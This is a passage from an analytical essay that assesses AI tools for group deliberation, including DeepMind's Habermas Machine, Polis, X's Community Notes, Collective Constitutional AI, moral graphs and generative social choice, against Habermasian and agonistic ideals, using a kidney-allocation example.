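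| | Surgeon | Statistician | Woman of 35 | Nurse | Man of 60 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |

A has the higher mean and wins a majority vote by three to two. B wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, because its lowest score is 4 and A's is 2. B also wins if we multiply the scores, as in Nash's method for finding a fair bargain, since its product is 2,000 and A's is 1,372.

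The machine's predecessor used rules of this kind. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, put them all on one scale with a single number, α, for how much the rule dislikes inequality:

group score = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ is the first person's predicted agreement and n is the number of people. When α is 0, the formula gives the mean. As α approaches 1, it gives the nth root of the scores' product, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. In the kidney example, A wins when α is 0.5 and B wins when it is 0.6, so a small change in a setting that the participants never see would determine whether the statement protects the man of 60.

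Bakker and colleagues compared the rules in an experiment and found no reliable difference in people's average or lowest agreement. Perhaps the candidates were seldom as different as A and B. If the drafting model writes 16 versions of roughly the same compromise, the choice of rule hardly matters. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rule would not matter in a bitter dispute.

The 2024 machine combines rankings instead of scores, using the Schulze method, which Habermolt also uses. This method prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, so B could not win merely because the drafting model had produced three versions of A. In their 2026 paper, the developers give two reasons for preferring rankings. Adding up scores assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, which is questionable, and it may reward exaggeration. If the nurse and the man of 60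 wrote so passionately that their predicted scores for B rose from 4 to 7, B's total would rise from 23 to 29 and beat A's 25. Their rankings would stay the same, because they already put B first.

The drawback is that rankings don't show how strongly people object to a candidate. If three people prefer A but could easily live with B, while the other two prefer B and can hardly bear A, the rankings record only the three-to-two split. With only these two candidates, the Schulze method follows the majority and picks A.

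None of these rules checks whether everyone accepts the winner, as (U) requires. Even B leaves two people at the midpoint of the scale. The machine returns the highest-ranked statement, however weak its support. According to the 2026 paper, an organiser could change the rule, for instance to give a minority more influence. The patients would then have good reason to want a say in choosing the rule before anyone counted their votes.

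### The machine against human mediators

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

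This is a modest lead over beginners, not professional mediators. There was also no critique round, so the experiment compared only first drafts, and a good mediator may do most of her work after the parties have objected. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers had allowed for length.

A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those of the human mediators. The readers saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, so the machine's advantage over these mediators seems to have been better drafting rather than greater fairness. The machine also took seconds to produce a statement, while the mediators took minutes.

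In the experiments that included critiques, between 64 and 68 per cent of final choices favoured the revised statement. This might have been because people prefer a text they have worked on, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements, some of which the machine had written without seeing the critiques. These participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. Bakker and colleagues had already found that when the earlier system silently left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from the result. Both findings are good evidence that what participants write affects whether they can accept the text.

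### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants said how far they agreed with a claim such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement by the difference between the two camps:

group agreement = larger camp's share of the group − smaller camp's share

A group split three to two scores 20 points for agreement, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. A group split three to two gains 40 points when one member joins the majority, so an average rise of eight would result if this happened in one group out of five and nobody else changed sides. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

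"Unanimous" means only that all members were on the same side of the question. Five people who each agreed a little, for five different reasons, would count as unanimous, so the index cannot detect a rational consensus.

In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not rise. This is surprising for anyone who expects people to agree more after reading each other's reasons. But the participants could not reply to one another, so the experiment compares the machine with silent reading, not with conversation. They also wrote no critiques, and may have thought less about the questions as a result.

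In the experiment with human mediators, the researchers found a similar rise in agreement in rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's. This unplanned analysis covers only the mediators' better statements, but it suggests that private mediation can increase agreement whether a person or a machine does the drafting. It also makes the lack of a critique round a less likely explanation for the silent readers' result, since the groups with human mediators also had no critique round.

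### More words for the minority, more people in the majority

A system that looks for popular statements might just repeat the majority's view. To check, the researchers used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and placed each opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. If the majority's opinions were at 100 on the line and the minority's at 0, the first statement would be at 71 and the revised one at 64.

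Participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32 per cent of the time and the minority 20 to 26 per cent. So minorities were losing more members than they gained, even though the statements gave them slightly more than their share. At a kidney hearing, the older patients might get a sentence about their long wait, and two of them might then come to support the life-years rule, either because they learned something from the statement or because they were tired of being outnumbered. The researchers found no sign that people shifted simply because they had seen more statements on the majority's side.

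The line between "yes" and "no" is also a rough measure. A text's position on it explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how far its writer said they agreed with the claim, and it takes no account of people's reasons. A statement that asks for more credit for waiting time could give the man of 60 his full weight on this measure, even though his complaint was that the hospital had given up on him.

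### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. The developers also worked with the Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who were representative of the British public in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed the same nine questions. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, they did not hear from experts.

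Agreement within the groups rose again. The researchers also found some evidence on five questions that separate groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to have fewer people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
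| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but this could easily be due to chance. Because there were nine questions, one or two of the marginal results may also be due to chance.

Unlike the like-minded groups in Colorado, the assembly's groups shifted in the same direction on prisons and asylum, so their growing agreement is a less doubtful sign. But the same machine wrote the statements for all of them, so any slant it had could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the way groups moved, which is reassuring, though a study of this size could miss a weak link. They had no comparison group that thought about the same questions without the machine, so we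 cannot tell how much of the shift it caused.

### The evidence since 2024

The evidence for the machine still seems to come from its developers. When Palomo Hernández examined the design in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), only they had tested it. Their 2026 paper reports no new trial, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments, although the questions and data are public.

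*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, contrasts the trials with a less favourable survey, in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for deliberative tasks. The respondents did not judge any actual AI output, so they may doubt the idea but still like the result. The review also describes all 5,734 British participants as a representative sample, but only the assembly was one. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested simulated discussions, whereas the Habermas Machine simulates only a vote.

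The machine is also old by AI standards, since it runs on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. In 2024 it still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model that the developers had given instructions but no special training. Models have improved so much since then that a new version might draft much better statements, but this would not address the objections to the procedure.

### The procedure and the ideal

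The developers explain the name by saying that Habermas thought rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate in ideal circumstances. He did not intend this as a prediction. Palomo Hernández adds that in a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and claimed only that the results of deliberation may be presumed reasonable until someone shows otherwise.

A fairer way to judge the name is to compare the procedure with the conditions of the ideal speech situation.

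| Condition | The machine's procedure |
|---|---|
| All affected may take part | The organiser chooses the participants |
| Equal chances to speak | Everyone has the same time to write, and every ranking counts once |
| Anyone may question any assertion | Members can criticise the group's statement but not each other's opinions |
| Anyone may introduce any topic | The organiser sets the question |
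| Sincerity | The system assumes it |
| Freedom from coercion | Members write in private |
| Only argument decides | Predicted and actual rankings decide |

In some ways the machine comes closer to the ideal than a public hearing does, and this benefits people whom others usually talk over. A dialysis patient can criticise the life-years rule without her kidney specialist knowing who wrote the criticism. A few people can't dominate the discussion, as they do on juries, where three of the twelve members typically make half the contributions, and nobody can win attention through rank. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

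Privacy also makes insincerity harder to detect. A transplant centre could coach its staff to write as worried relatives, and no other participant could question them. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine relies on honest input and that people who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it.

The machine departs furthest from the ideal on the condition that only argument may decide. Suppose the statistician knows that the survival model overestimates the benefit for patients with diabetes. In a discourse he could explain this, and anyone who still wanted to use the model would have to answer him. In the machine's procedure, a candidate statement that includes his point wins only if the others seem likely to rank it highly, and they may prefer one that is easier to read. He can raise the point again in his critique, but nobody has to reply. The machine also does not check facts.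 Its developers acknowledged this in 2024 and recommended using it within a larger process with other safeguards.

A discussion that meets more of the conditions is not always better, so the table does not show that the machine is worse than a hearing. If the older patients would say nothing in front of their doctors, a private procedure in which participants never reply to each other may still record more of their objections.

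### Agreement as a product

Palomo Hernández makes four criticisms, about the goal of deliberation, the role of the participants, the choice of topics and the values behind the design. The first is the most important for discourse ethics. In his view, the machine treats agreement as something deliberation has to produce, so a discussion that ends without it has failed. On this reading, Habermas treats agreement as a presupposition of discussion and requires only that participants be open to it, because someone who merely wants to impose a position is acting strategically.

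In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Alessandro Volpe (2025) thinks AI can help people deliberate but questions the nature of the agreement that a "generator of consensus" would produce. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe also holds that consensus is a precondition of discourse for Habermas, not its purpose, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating.

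A surgeon who defends the life-years rule to the man of 60 wants him to agree because of her reasons, and if he doesn't, she learns that her reasons are not enough. A drafter whose only task is to get his signature can change the wording until he stops objecting. "Every patient matters, and we should use kidneys wisely" might get five signatures without settling the dispute. But Habermas is a little stricter about agreement than his defenders suggest. He thought a valid norm is one everybody could accept, so on moral questions agreement is more than an assumption people make for the sake of discussion.

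The developers had partly anticipated the criticism. In 2024 they wrote that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't share all of its content. In 2026 they defined common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement could therefore say that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which might serve as the agenda for a later vote. The developers compare one form of this outcome to meta-consensus.

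This reply counters the charge that the machine cannot tolerate disagreement. Even in the set of groups where unanimity rose to 38.6 per cent, most groups were still not unanimous afterwards. But the reply makes the name "Habermas Machine" harder to justify, because accepting something for the sake of conversation is much less than being convinced of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the trials, where the researchers counted people moving to the same side as a success. If a clear account of a disagreement is a good outcome, a group that remains split three to two may have done just as well as one that agrees.

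Researchers could settle part of this dispute by counting how many winning statements name a disagreement and how many cover it with vague wording. They could also test whether people who endorsed a statement interpret it in the same way. Neither study would settle whether deliberation *ought* to aim at agreement, and Mouffe would object even to an honest and precise consensus statement.

Tessler and colleagues warn that with very large groups the machine might produce short, bland statements, and that a summary of 1,000 opinions would be hard to check. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the clusters. People could inspect the statements at each stage. But if 300 of the thousand are older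 patients, with three at every table, and each table's statement follows its majority, their objection will appear in none of the 100 statements and be lost before the second stage. The objection would survive if every statement gave the minority view weight in proportion to its share, as the statements did in groups of five, but nobody yet knows whether they would do so over three stages.

### Deliberation without conversation

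Palomo Hernández also objects to how little the participants do. They write twice and evaluate drafts twice, always alone, and the machine does everything in between. He concludes that this is not deliberation, because nobody defends a view to anyone else. In the 2026 conference paper *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, Reber likewise thinks that such tools resemble sophisticated surveys, and calls the machine's name one of the last misinterpretations Habermas suffered before his death.

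The comparison with a survey is a little unfair, because a survey does not show respondents a draft of their joint view and then revise it in response to their objections. But the comparison is accurate in that participants have no contact with one another. Low and colleagues, who built Habermolt, make the opposite complaint that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion goes on, so the machine saves the mediator's time but not theirs.

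In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who make policy by typing to a machine. He argues that deliberation is a social process, and that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. The surgeon and the man of 60 could endorse the same paragraph without thinking any better of each other, and the trials did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust those who disagreed with them.

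The developers largely concede the point. In 2024 they wrote that private mediation may lose the chance to build relationships, and in 2026 that it lacks much of the trust, empathy and reciprocity of a meeting. They add that the loss may matter more in some settings. People resolving a conflict may need to trust each other, while people revising a document may mainly need a good text. A decision can also affect far more people than could fit in a room, and a meeting benefits only those who attend. After the trials, participants often reported that they had learned about other people's views.

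Researchers could test much of Sætra's criticism by randomly assigning groups to the machine, a moderated conversation or both. They could ask members before and after what they think of their opponents, and six months later whether they still support the result. The weekend of discussion that made Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less suggests that conversation has an effect worth measuring. Sætra also fears that people will assume the machine's statements are neutral and examine them less critically. Participants in the trials knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could run a simple test by showing people identical statements, some labelled with a human author's name and some with the machine's.

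Palomo Hernández attributes participants' changes of mind to the machine imposing a text it has calculated to be acceptable, not to an exchange of arguments. The trials cannot rule this out, because a group statement passes on some of the other members' reasons but also shows each reader where the group stands, and people may conform to that. Another experiment could give some groups statements without reasons. If agreement rose just as much in those groups, Palomo Hernández would have a strong case. If it rose less, the reasons must have contributed to the rise in the other groups.

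Experiments alone cannot settle whether the procedure is "deliberation", since the answer depends partly on how the word is defined. It is not a discourse by Habermas's definition, because participants who dispute a claim cannot ask each other to justify it.

### Questions, values and power

For the trials, the researchers wrote 175 example questions, from which a language model generated about 10,000. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that a democratic public should control its own agenda. He notes that one example asked whether it would be good to "further" increase taxes on corporations, a word that may suggest taxes have already gone up a lot. But he concedes that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine. A transplant authority, for example, could let the patients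 decide what to discuss.

The form of the question would still need care. A yes-or-no question such as "Should kidneys go to those who gain the most years?" divides people into two camps, which the developers' index requires. An open question such as "How should we share out the kidneys?" leaves room for a rule that nobody has thought of, but has no "yes" and "no" sides to count.

Palomo Hernández's remaining criticism is that the developers treat efficiency, fairness and scale as neutral standards for judging deliberation, and that their idea of fairness is utilitarian. His evidence for the utilitarian charge comes from the 2022 model, whose main version maximised average agreement. It does not fit the 2024 machine, which never adds up satisfaction. His better point is that deliberation should help people reflect on what to want, whereas the machine mostly looks for the text that best fits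 what they already want. The critique round gives participants some opportunity to reflect, but they do so alone.

He also asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that a helpful mediator is good publicity for a company that wants less regulation of AI. This may be true, but it doesn't affect the results, which others can check against the public data. Google's motives matter more to the question of who would run the machine. Zaghouani reports a wider argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that faith in technical solutions makes public life less political. As Zaghouani summarises it, optimized text replaces political agency, and participants deal with a system directly instead of through intermediaries.

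A patients' association is an intermediary of this kind. Its members meet, discover that they share a grievance and put it into words, as Fraser's counterpublics do. If the authority instead collects 1,000 private opinions and receives a polished paragraph summarizing them, it may see less reason to meet the association, and the patients may never find out that hundreds of others feel abandoned by the hospital.

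The developers answer that the machine's outputs are proposals that participants may criticise, change or reject, and that the system is not meant to make binding policy by itself. That rule is sensible, but it would depend on the authority using the machine to follow it. Officials, especially those short of time, would find it hard to treat a text endorsed by most of 1,000 patients as one suggestion among many. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy such systems, and whether the results would hold up in a real political dispute. Trials with small groups of strangers and no decision at stake cannot settle either question. A city or hospital that adopted the machine could provide some evidence if someone recorded whether it still met organised groups and how often it departed from the machine's text.

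### Tracing and contesting a sentence

Zaghouani proposes a design that would meet some of these objections. The system would link each clause of a group statement to the contributions that seem to have influenced it. To test a link, it would rewrite the statement without the contribution and check whether the clause changed. Each draft would have to name an unresolved conflict of values. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round. People would have to ratify the final text and could veto it. Zaghouani also proposes tests of the design but has no results yet.

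With such a tool, the man of 60 might trace "patients want more credit for waiting time" to his own contribution and have it changed to say that long-waiting patients feel the hospital has given up on them. This would give him more direct control over how the statement represents him than the 2024 machine did, which only let him submit a general critique. He still could not ask the surgeon why she thinks ten years of his life should count for less than fifteen of someone else's, or hear her answer.

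## Other tools for finding agreement or mapping disagreement

Most other tools for consulting large groups also don't let one participant question another. They collect votes, ratings or short statements and calculate from these how far people agree. "Agreement" then means whatever the formula measures, so the same votes can put a statement first under one formula but not under another.

### Polis and the product of opinion groups

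Polis, a free web application that dates from 2012, asks participants to write short statements on a topic and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. It has no reply button, so someone who objects to a statement can only vote against it or write a new one. Citizens in Taiwan used it to debate how the government should regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software gets from votes to agreement:

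1. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It reduces this table of votes to a map on which people who vote alike lie close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups.
4. It estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares.

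estimated agreement in a group = (1 + votes to agree) / (2 + all votes)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from looking like unanimity. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and she agrees, the estimate is 2/3. Small and colleagues call the product of the groups' estimates "group-aware consensus". Suppose a consultation on kidneys produces two groups of equal size:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Product |
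|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys should go to whoever gains the most years | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.38 |
| Some kidneys should go to those who have waited longest | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Averaging the two groups' levels of support lets high support in one group make up for low support in the other. Multiplying them makes this harder but not impossible. A statement with 100 per cent support in one group and 45 per cent in the other would score 0.45, higher than both statements in the table, although fewer than half of the second group agree with it.

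The product ignores the size of the groups, so 50 patients who vote as a bloc have as much influence on it as 5,000 other participants. This protects a minority well once the software has placed it in its own group. But the software forms groups from votes, not from age or illness, and older patients may vote like everyone else on most topics. Suppose they make up 30 per cent of each of the two groups, all of them oppose the life-years rule and everybody else supports it. The rule then has 70 per cent support in each group and a product of 0.49, and the report will list it as common ground.

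Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. If 65 per cent of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.42 with two groups and 0.12 with five. An organiser can therefore use the product to rank statements within one consultation, but not to compare two consultations.

Another formula determines which statements people see. New statements get a bonus that shrinks as votes come in. After that, the software more often shows statements that many people support or that help place people on the map. If the first few voters dislike the 60-year-old man's statement, fewer people will see it later.

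These calculations leave out people's reasons. Two people can agree that some kidneys should go to those who have waited longest, one out of fairness and the other because she distrusts the survival model. Tessler and colleagues, who favour their own approach, object that tools like Polis may miss the reasoning behind people's votes. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says organisers usually pass both the consensus statements and the divisive ones on to a live dialogue. Its guide to Polis also has a section on "the danger of engineering false consensus".

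*Computing Consensus*, a scholarly critique of the organisation, argues more generally that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Polis favours an idea of democracy in which citizens contribute opinions one sentence at a time on a topic the organisers have set.

### Community Notes and people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, gives most credit to agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes that correct misleading posts, and other contributors rate these notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Before March 2022, a note appeared under a post if a large enough majority of its raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the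 bar as 84 per cent. X then replaced the majority rule with a model of how people rate:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain that the model places raters and notes on a single line, using only the ratings. Raters who rate notes similarly end up close together. The product of a rater's and a note's positions is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The model can therefore attribute one-sided support to the note's position, and it credits the note with helpfulness mainly when support comes from both sides. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also reports. The live system adds other checks, such as how far to one side a note lies.

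In an invented example, ten people rate a note about the kidney rule. Nine of them are at +1 on the line and find it helpful, and one is at −1 and does not. Under the old rule, 90 per cent support would have been enough. Now suppose that the overall average is 0.2 and that no rater is especially lenient or strict. These numbers fit the ratings exactly:

rating from the nine: 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

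rating from the one: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The note's helpfulness is 0.3, so X does not show it. Ninety supporters at +1 would not change this. If the tenth rater had also found the note helpful, its position would be 0 and its helpfulness 0.8. (The real model also shrinks its estimates to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.)

This formula recognises only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people also differ along a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions and which is largely unrelated to left and right. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may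 simply have been less helpful. But the formula would give a note no credit for winning over both a patient who trusts hospital statistics and one who does not if the two patients vote for the same party.

The new rule may have changed how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Contributors split less neatly into two camps afterwards, yet the share of negative interactions rose from 0.32 to 0.39. An agonist might welcome this, since people still opposed one another but less often along party lines. The rise in negative interactions might also come from the incentives for new contributors. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, and finding a flaw in a note takes less work than confirming its sources. The study had no control group, so other changes at X could also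 account for the results.

Requiring agreement across camps means that fewer notes become visible and that they appear later. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which only about 13 per cent of posts with at least one note had a visible one. Estimates of the delay range from 26 hours after the post, in the same research, to an average of 14 days, in a report covered by Fortune (2025). Both delays are long for a false claim that spreads within hours.

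People can also campaign against a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though the subscribers may not have caused the change.

Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an automated writer that its designers tuned to get as many notes as possible past the agreement test. It drafts several candidates, submits the most promising and deletes notes that seem unlikely to pass. Human raters still judge each note, but this tuning rewards avoiding any subject on which the camps will not agree. X's Collaborative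 Notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), give people a little more influence over the wording, because contributors can suggest changes to an AI draft and a language model then revises it.

A note can pass the test and still be false if both camps share the same mistake. This matters more as the method spreads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the company now uses such notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of outside fact-checkers.

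### Choosing a model's values

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They used Polis to let about 1,000 members of the American public help write a constitution, the list of principles on which Anthropic trains its models. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with high group-aware consensus into principles, trained a small model on them and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own list.

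The two lists overlapped by roughly half, but the public's list placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias. But the filter removed statements that divided the opinion groups, such as those about whether an AI system should put the common good before individual liberty. A constitution made this way therefore gives the model the least guidance on divisive questions, where people most need to know whose view it will follow.

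Later public input has mostly been advisory. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and changed parts of its rules in response. Anthropic's own staff again wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

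Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman thought that votes on short rules capture too little of what people care about. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) they proposed the moral graph, a network of values joined by people's judgements about which are wiser. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request and writes a card describing what the participant thinks a good adviser should pay attention to. Other participants then see pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether he should accept his daughter's kidney. One card may focus on the medical risks, and another on whether the daughter feels free to refuse. If most participants think someone would become wiser by moving from the first value to the second, the graph records an arrow between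 them. The values that these arrows most strongly favour should guide the model in that kind of case.

The team tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not chosen their value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest even though those people had no extra votes, a result Young would have liked.

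The arrows come closer to discourse than votes on rules do, because a participant has to consider why somebody might change their mind. But that person is imagined, and the author of a card cannot answer the participant. The chatbot also words the cards, so some of the apparent agreement may come from its phrasing. The group's later work, including *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), extends the approach from AI models to institutions such as markets, but it is a research programme rather than a larger trial.

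### Several statements instead of one

Sometimes no single statement can represent everyone fairly. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed returning a short list in which each statement stands for an equal share of the people. If 1,000 residents are to get ten statements, each stands for 100 of them:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a statement that some 100 people would endorse as strongly as possible.
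2. The procedure assigns those 100 people to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the people who remain until it has ten statements.

The result is guaranteed to be proportional in the sense that no 100 people can name another statement that they would all rate at least, say, 5 out of 7 while all rating their assigned statements below 5. If 300 residents are older patients who share a strong objection to the kidney rule, about three of the ten statements should express it. Under the staged version of the Habermas Machine, their objection could be lost at the first tables of ten.

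The guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts people's ratings correctly. A 2025 follow-up by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia allows for errors of limited size. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 Americans, 84 said the list of five statements represented them excellently or exceptionally well.

A group smaller than the quota is not guaranteed representation on the list, so if 40 rural patients cannot reach the hospital in time, the list may still include nothing about transport. The authority would learn from the list which positions people hold and in what proportions, but it would still need one rule for allocating kidneys.

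### Preparing people to talk

AI can instead help people before they talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested a chatbot that asks questions and leaves the answers to the person. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text chat in 391 groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked with the chatbot, some answered similar written questions alone, and some watched an unrelated video. The chatbot asked people to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason.

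The researchers scored the discussions on a version of the Discourse Quality Index, the measure that Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003. They report differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread of scores:

| Comparison | Gain in quality (d) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 |
| Chatbot against written questions | 0.27 |
| Chatbot against video, in groups that disagreed | 0.38 |

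These gains are modest, since a d of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The written questions made no detectable difference to quality, and people who answered them ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video. The chatbot did not help in the 88 groups whose members all started on the same side.

The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards a particular view, which makes it easier to reconcile with Habermas's ideal than a system that argues for a position. Over the whole session, participants changed their minds by about the same amount in all three conditions, but for those who had used the chatbot, more of the change came before the discussion began. They also reported a little more empathy for opponents after using it, though most such differences had faded by the end.

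The result calls for caution because the same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, and may have given higher scores to the way of speaking it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The index also favours formal argument over stories. In every group, all three members had prepared in the same way. At a kidney hearing, the surgeon might have prepared with the chatbot and the man of 60 without it, and nobody yet knows whether he would benefit from her preparation or fall further behind.

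Language can also keep people out of a discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes iDem, a European project that builds AI tools to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Between 92 and 96 per cent of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. The chapter also suggests that models could turn personal stories into structured arguments that institutions can use. That could help the woman on dialysis get a hearing, but the panel would not have to learn to listen to her, and any part of her story that did not fit an argument would be lost.

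In the German survey of 1,850 people, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, and those who distrusted AI were especially reluctant. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who reported the survey, call this an "AI penalty". If people behave as they answered, a hearing run by AI will attract people who like AI, and their agreement will be weak evidence of what the people who stayed away think. The organiser could reduce this problem by offering the same hearing without AI.

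### Designs that keep conflict in view

Agonistic designers want software to show people that a choice is contested. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), Andrew Shaw, Andre Ye, Ranjay Krishna and Amy Zhang drew on Mouffe to build an image generator that presents competing interpretations of a user's request. Someone who asked for a picture of "a deserving transplant patient", for example, might get several pictures with the disputes behind them, and would have to choose. In a laboratory study with 29 people, this interface prompted more reflection than three others, including one that only added demographic diversity to the images. Participants thought diversity with no political context was inauthentic.

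An earlier system, Jury Learning (2022), applies a similar idea to software that classifies text. Such software usually learns from the majority's judgement and treats the minority's as noise. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues had the developer choose a jury, for example six older patients and six surgeons, and trained the system to predict how each juror would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 per cent of classifications changed. People can then dispute the choice of jury, although the developer makes that choice and the jurors' votes are only predictions.

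Zaghouani does not call his proposed system agonistic, but it would give credit for recording conflict. It scores a draft statement like this:

score = a × endorsement + b × coverage + c × diversity − d × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure penalizes the draft for leaving out important criticisms. Participants' representatives would help set limits for the four weights before the discussion begins. If the weights b, c and d are zero, the system looks only for popular statements. However, the measures depend on how similar texts are in meaning, which is a crude test. "No patient should feel abandoned" is close in meaning to "the hospital has abandoned me" but leaves out the accusation.

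Tests of agonistic designs are still few and small, and the study of image generation measured individuals' reflection. Mouffe wants opponents who can organise and win, but an interface that displays a conflict gives neither side more power over the outcome.

### Which objections the tools answer

The tools answer different objections, and each leaves at least one serious objection open:

| Tool | Objection it helps to answer | Objection that remains |
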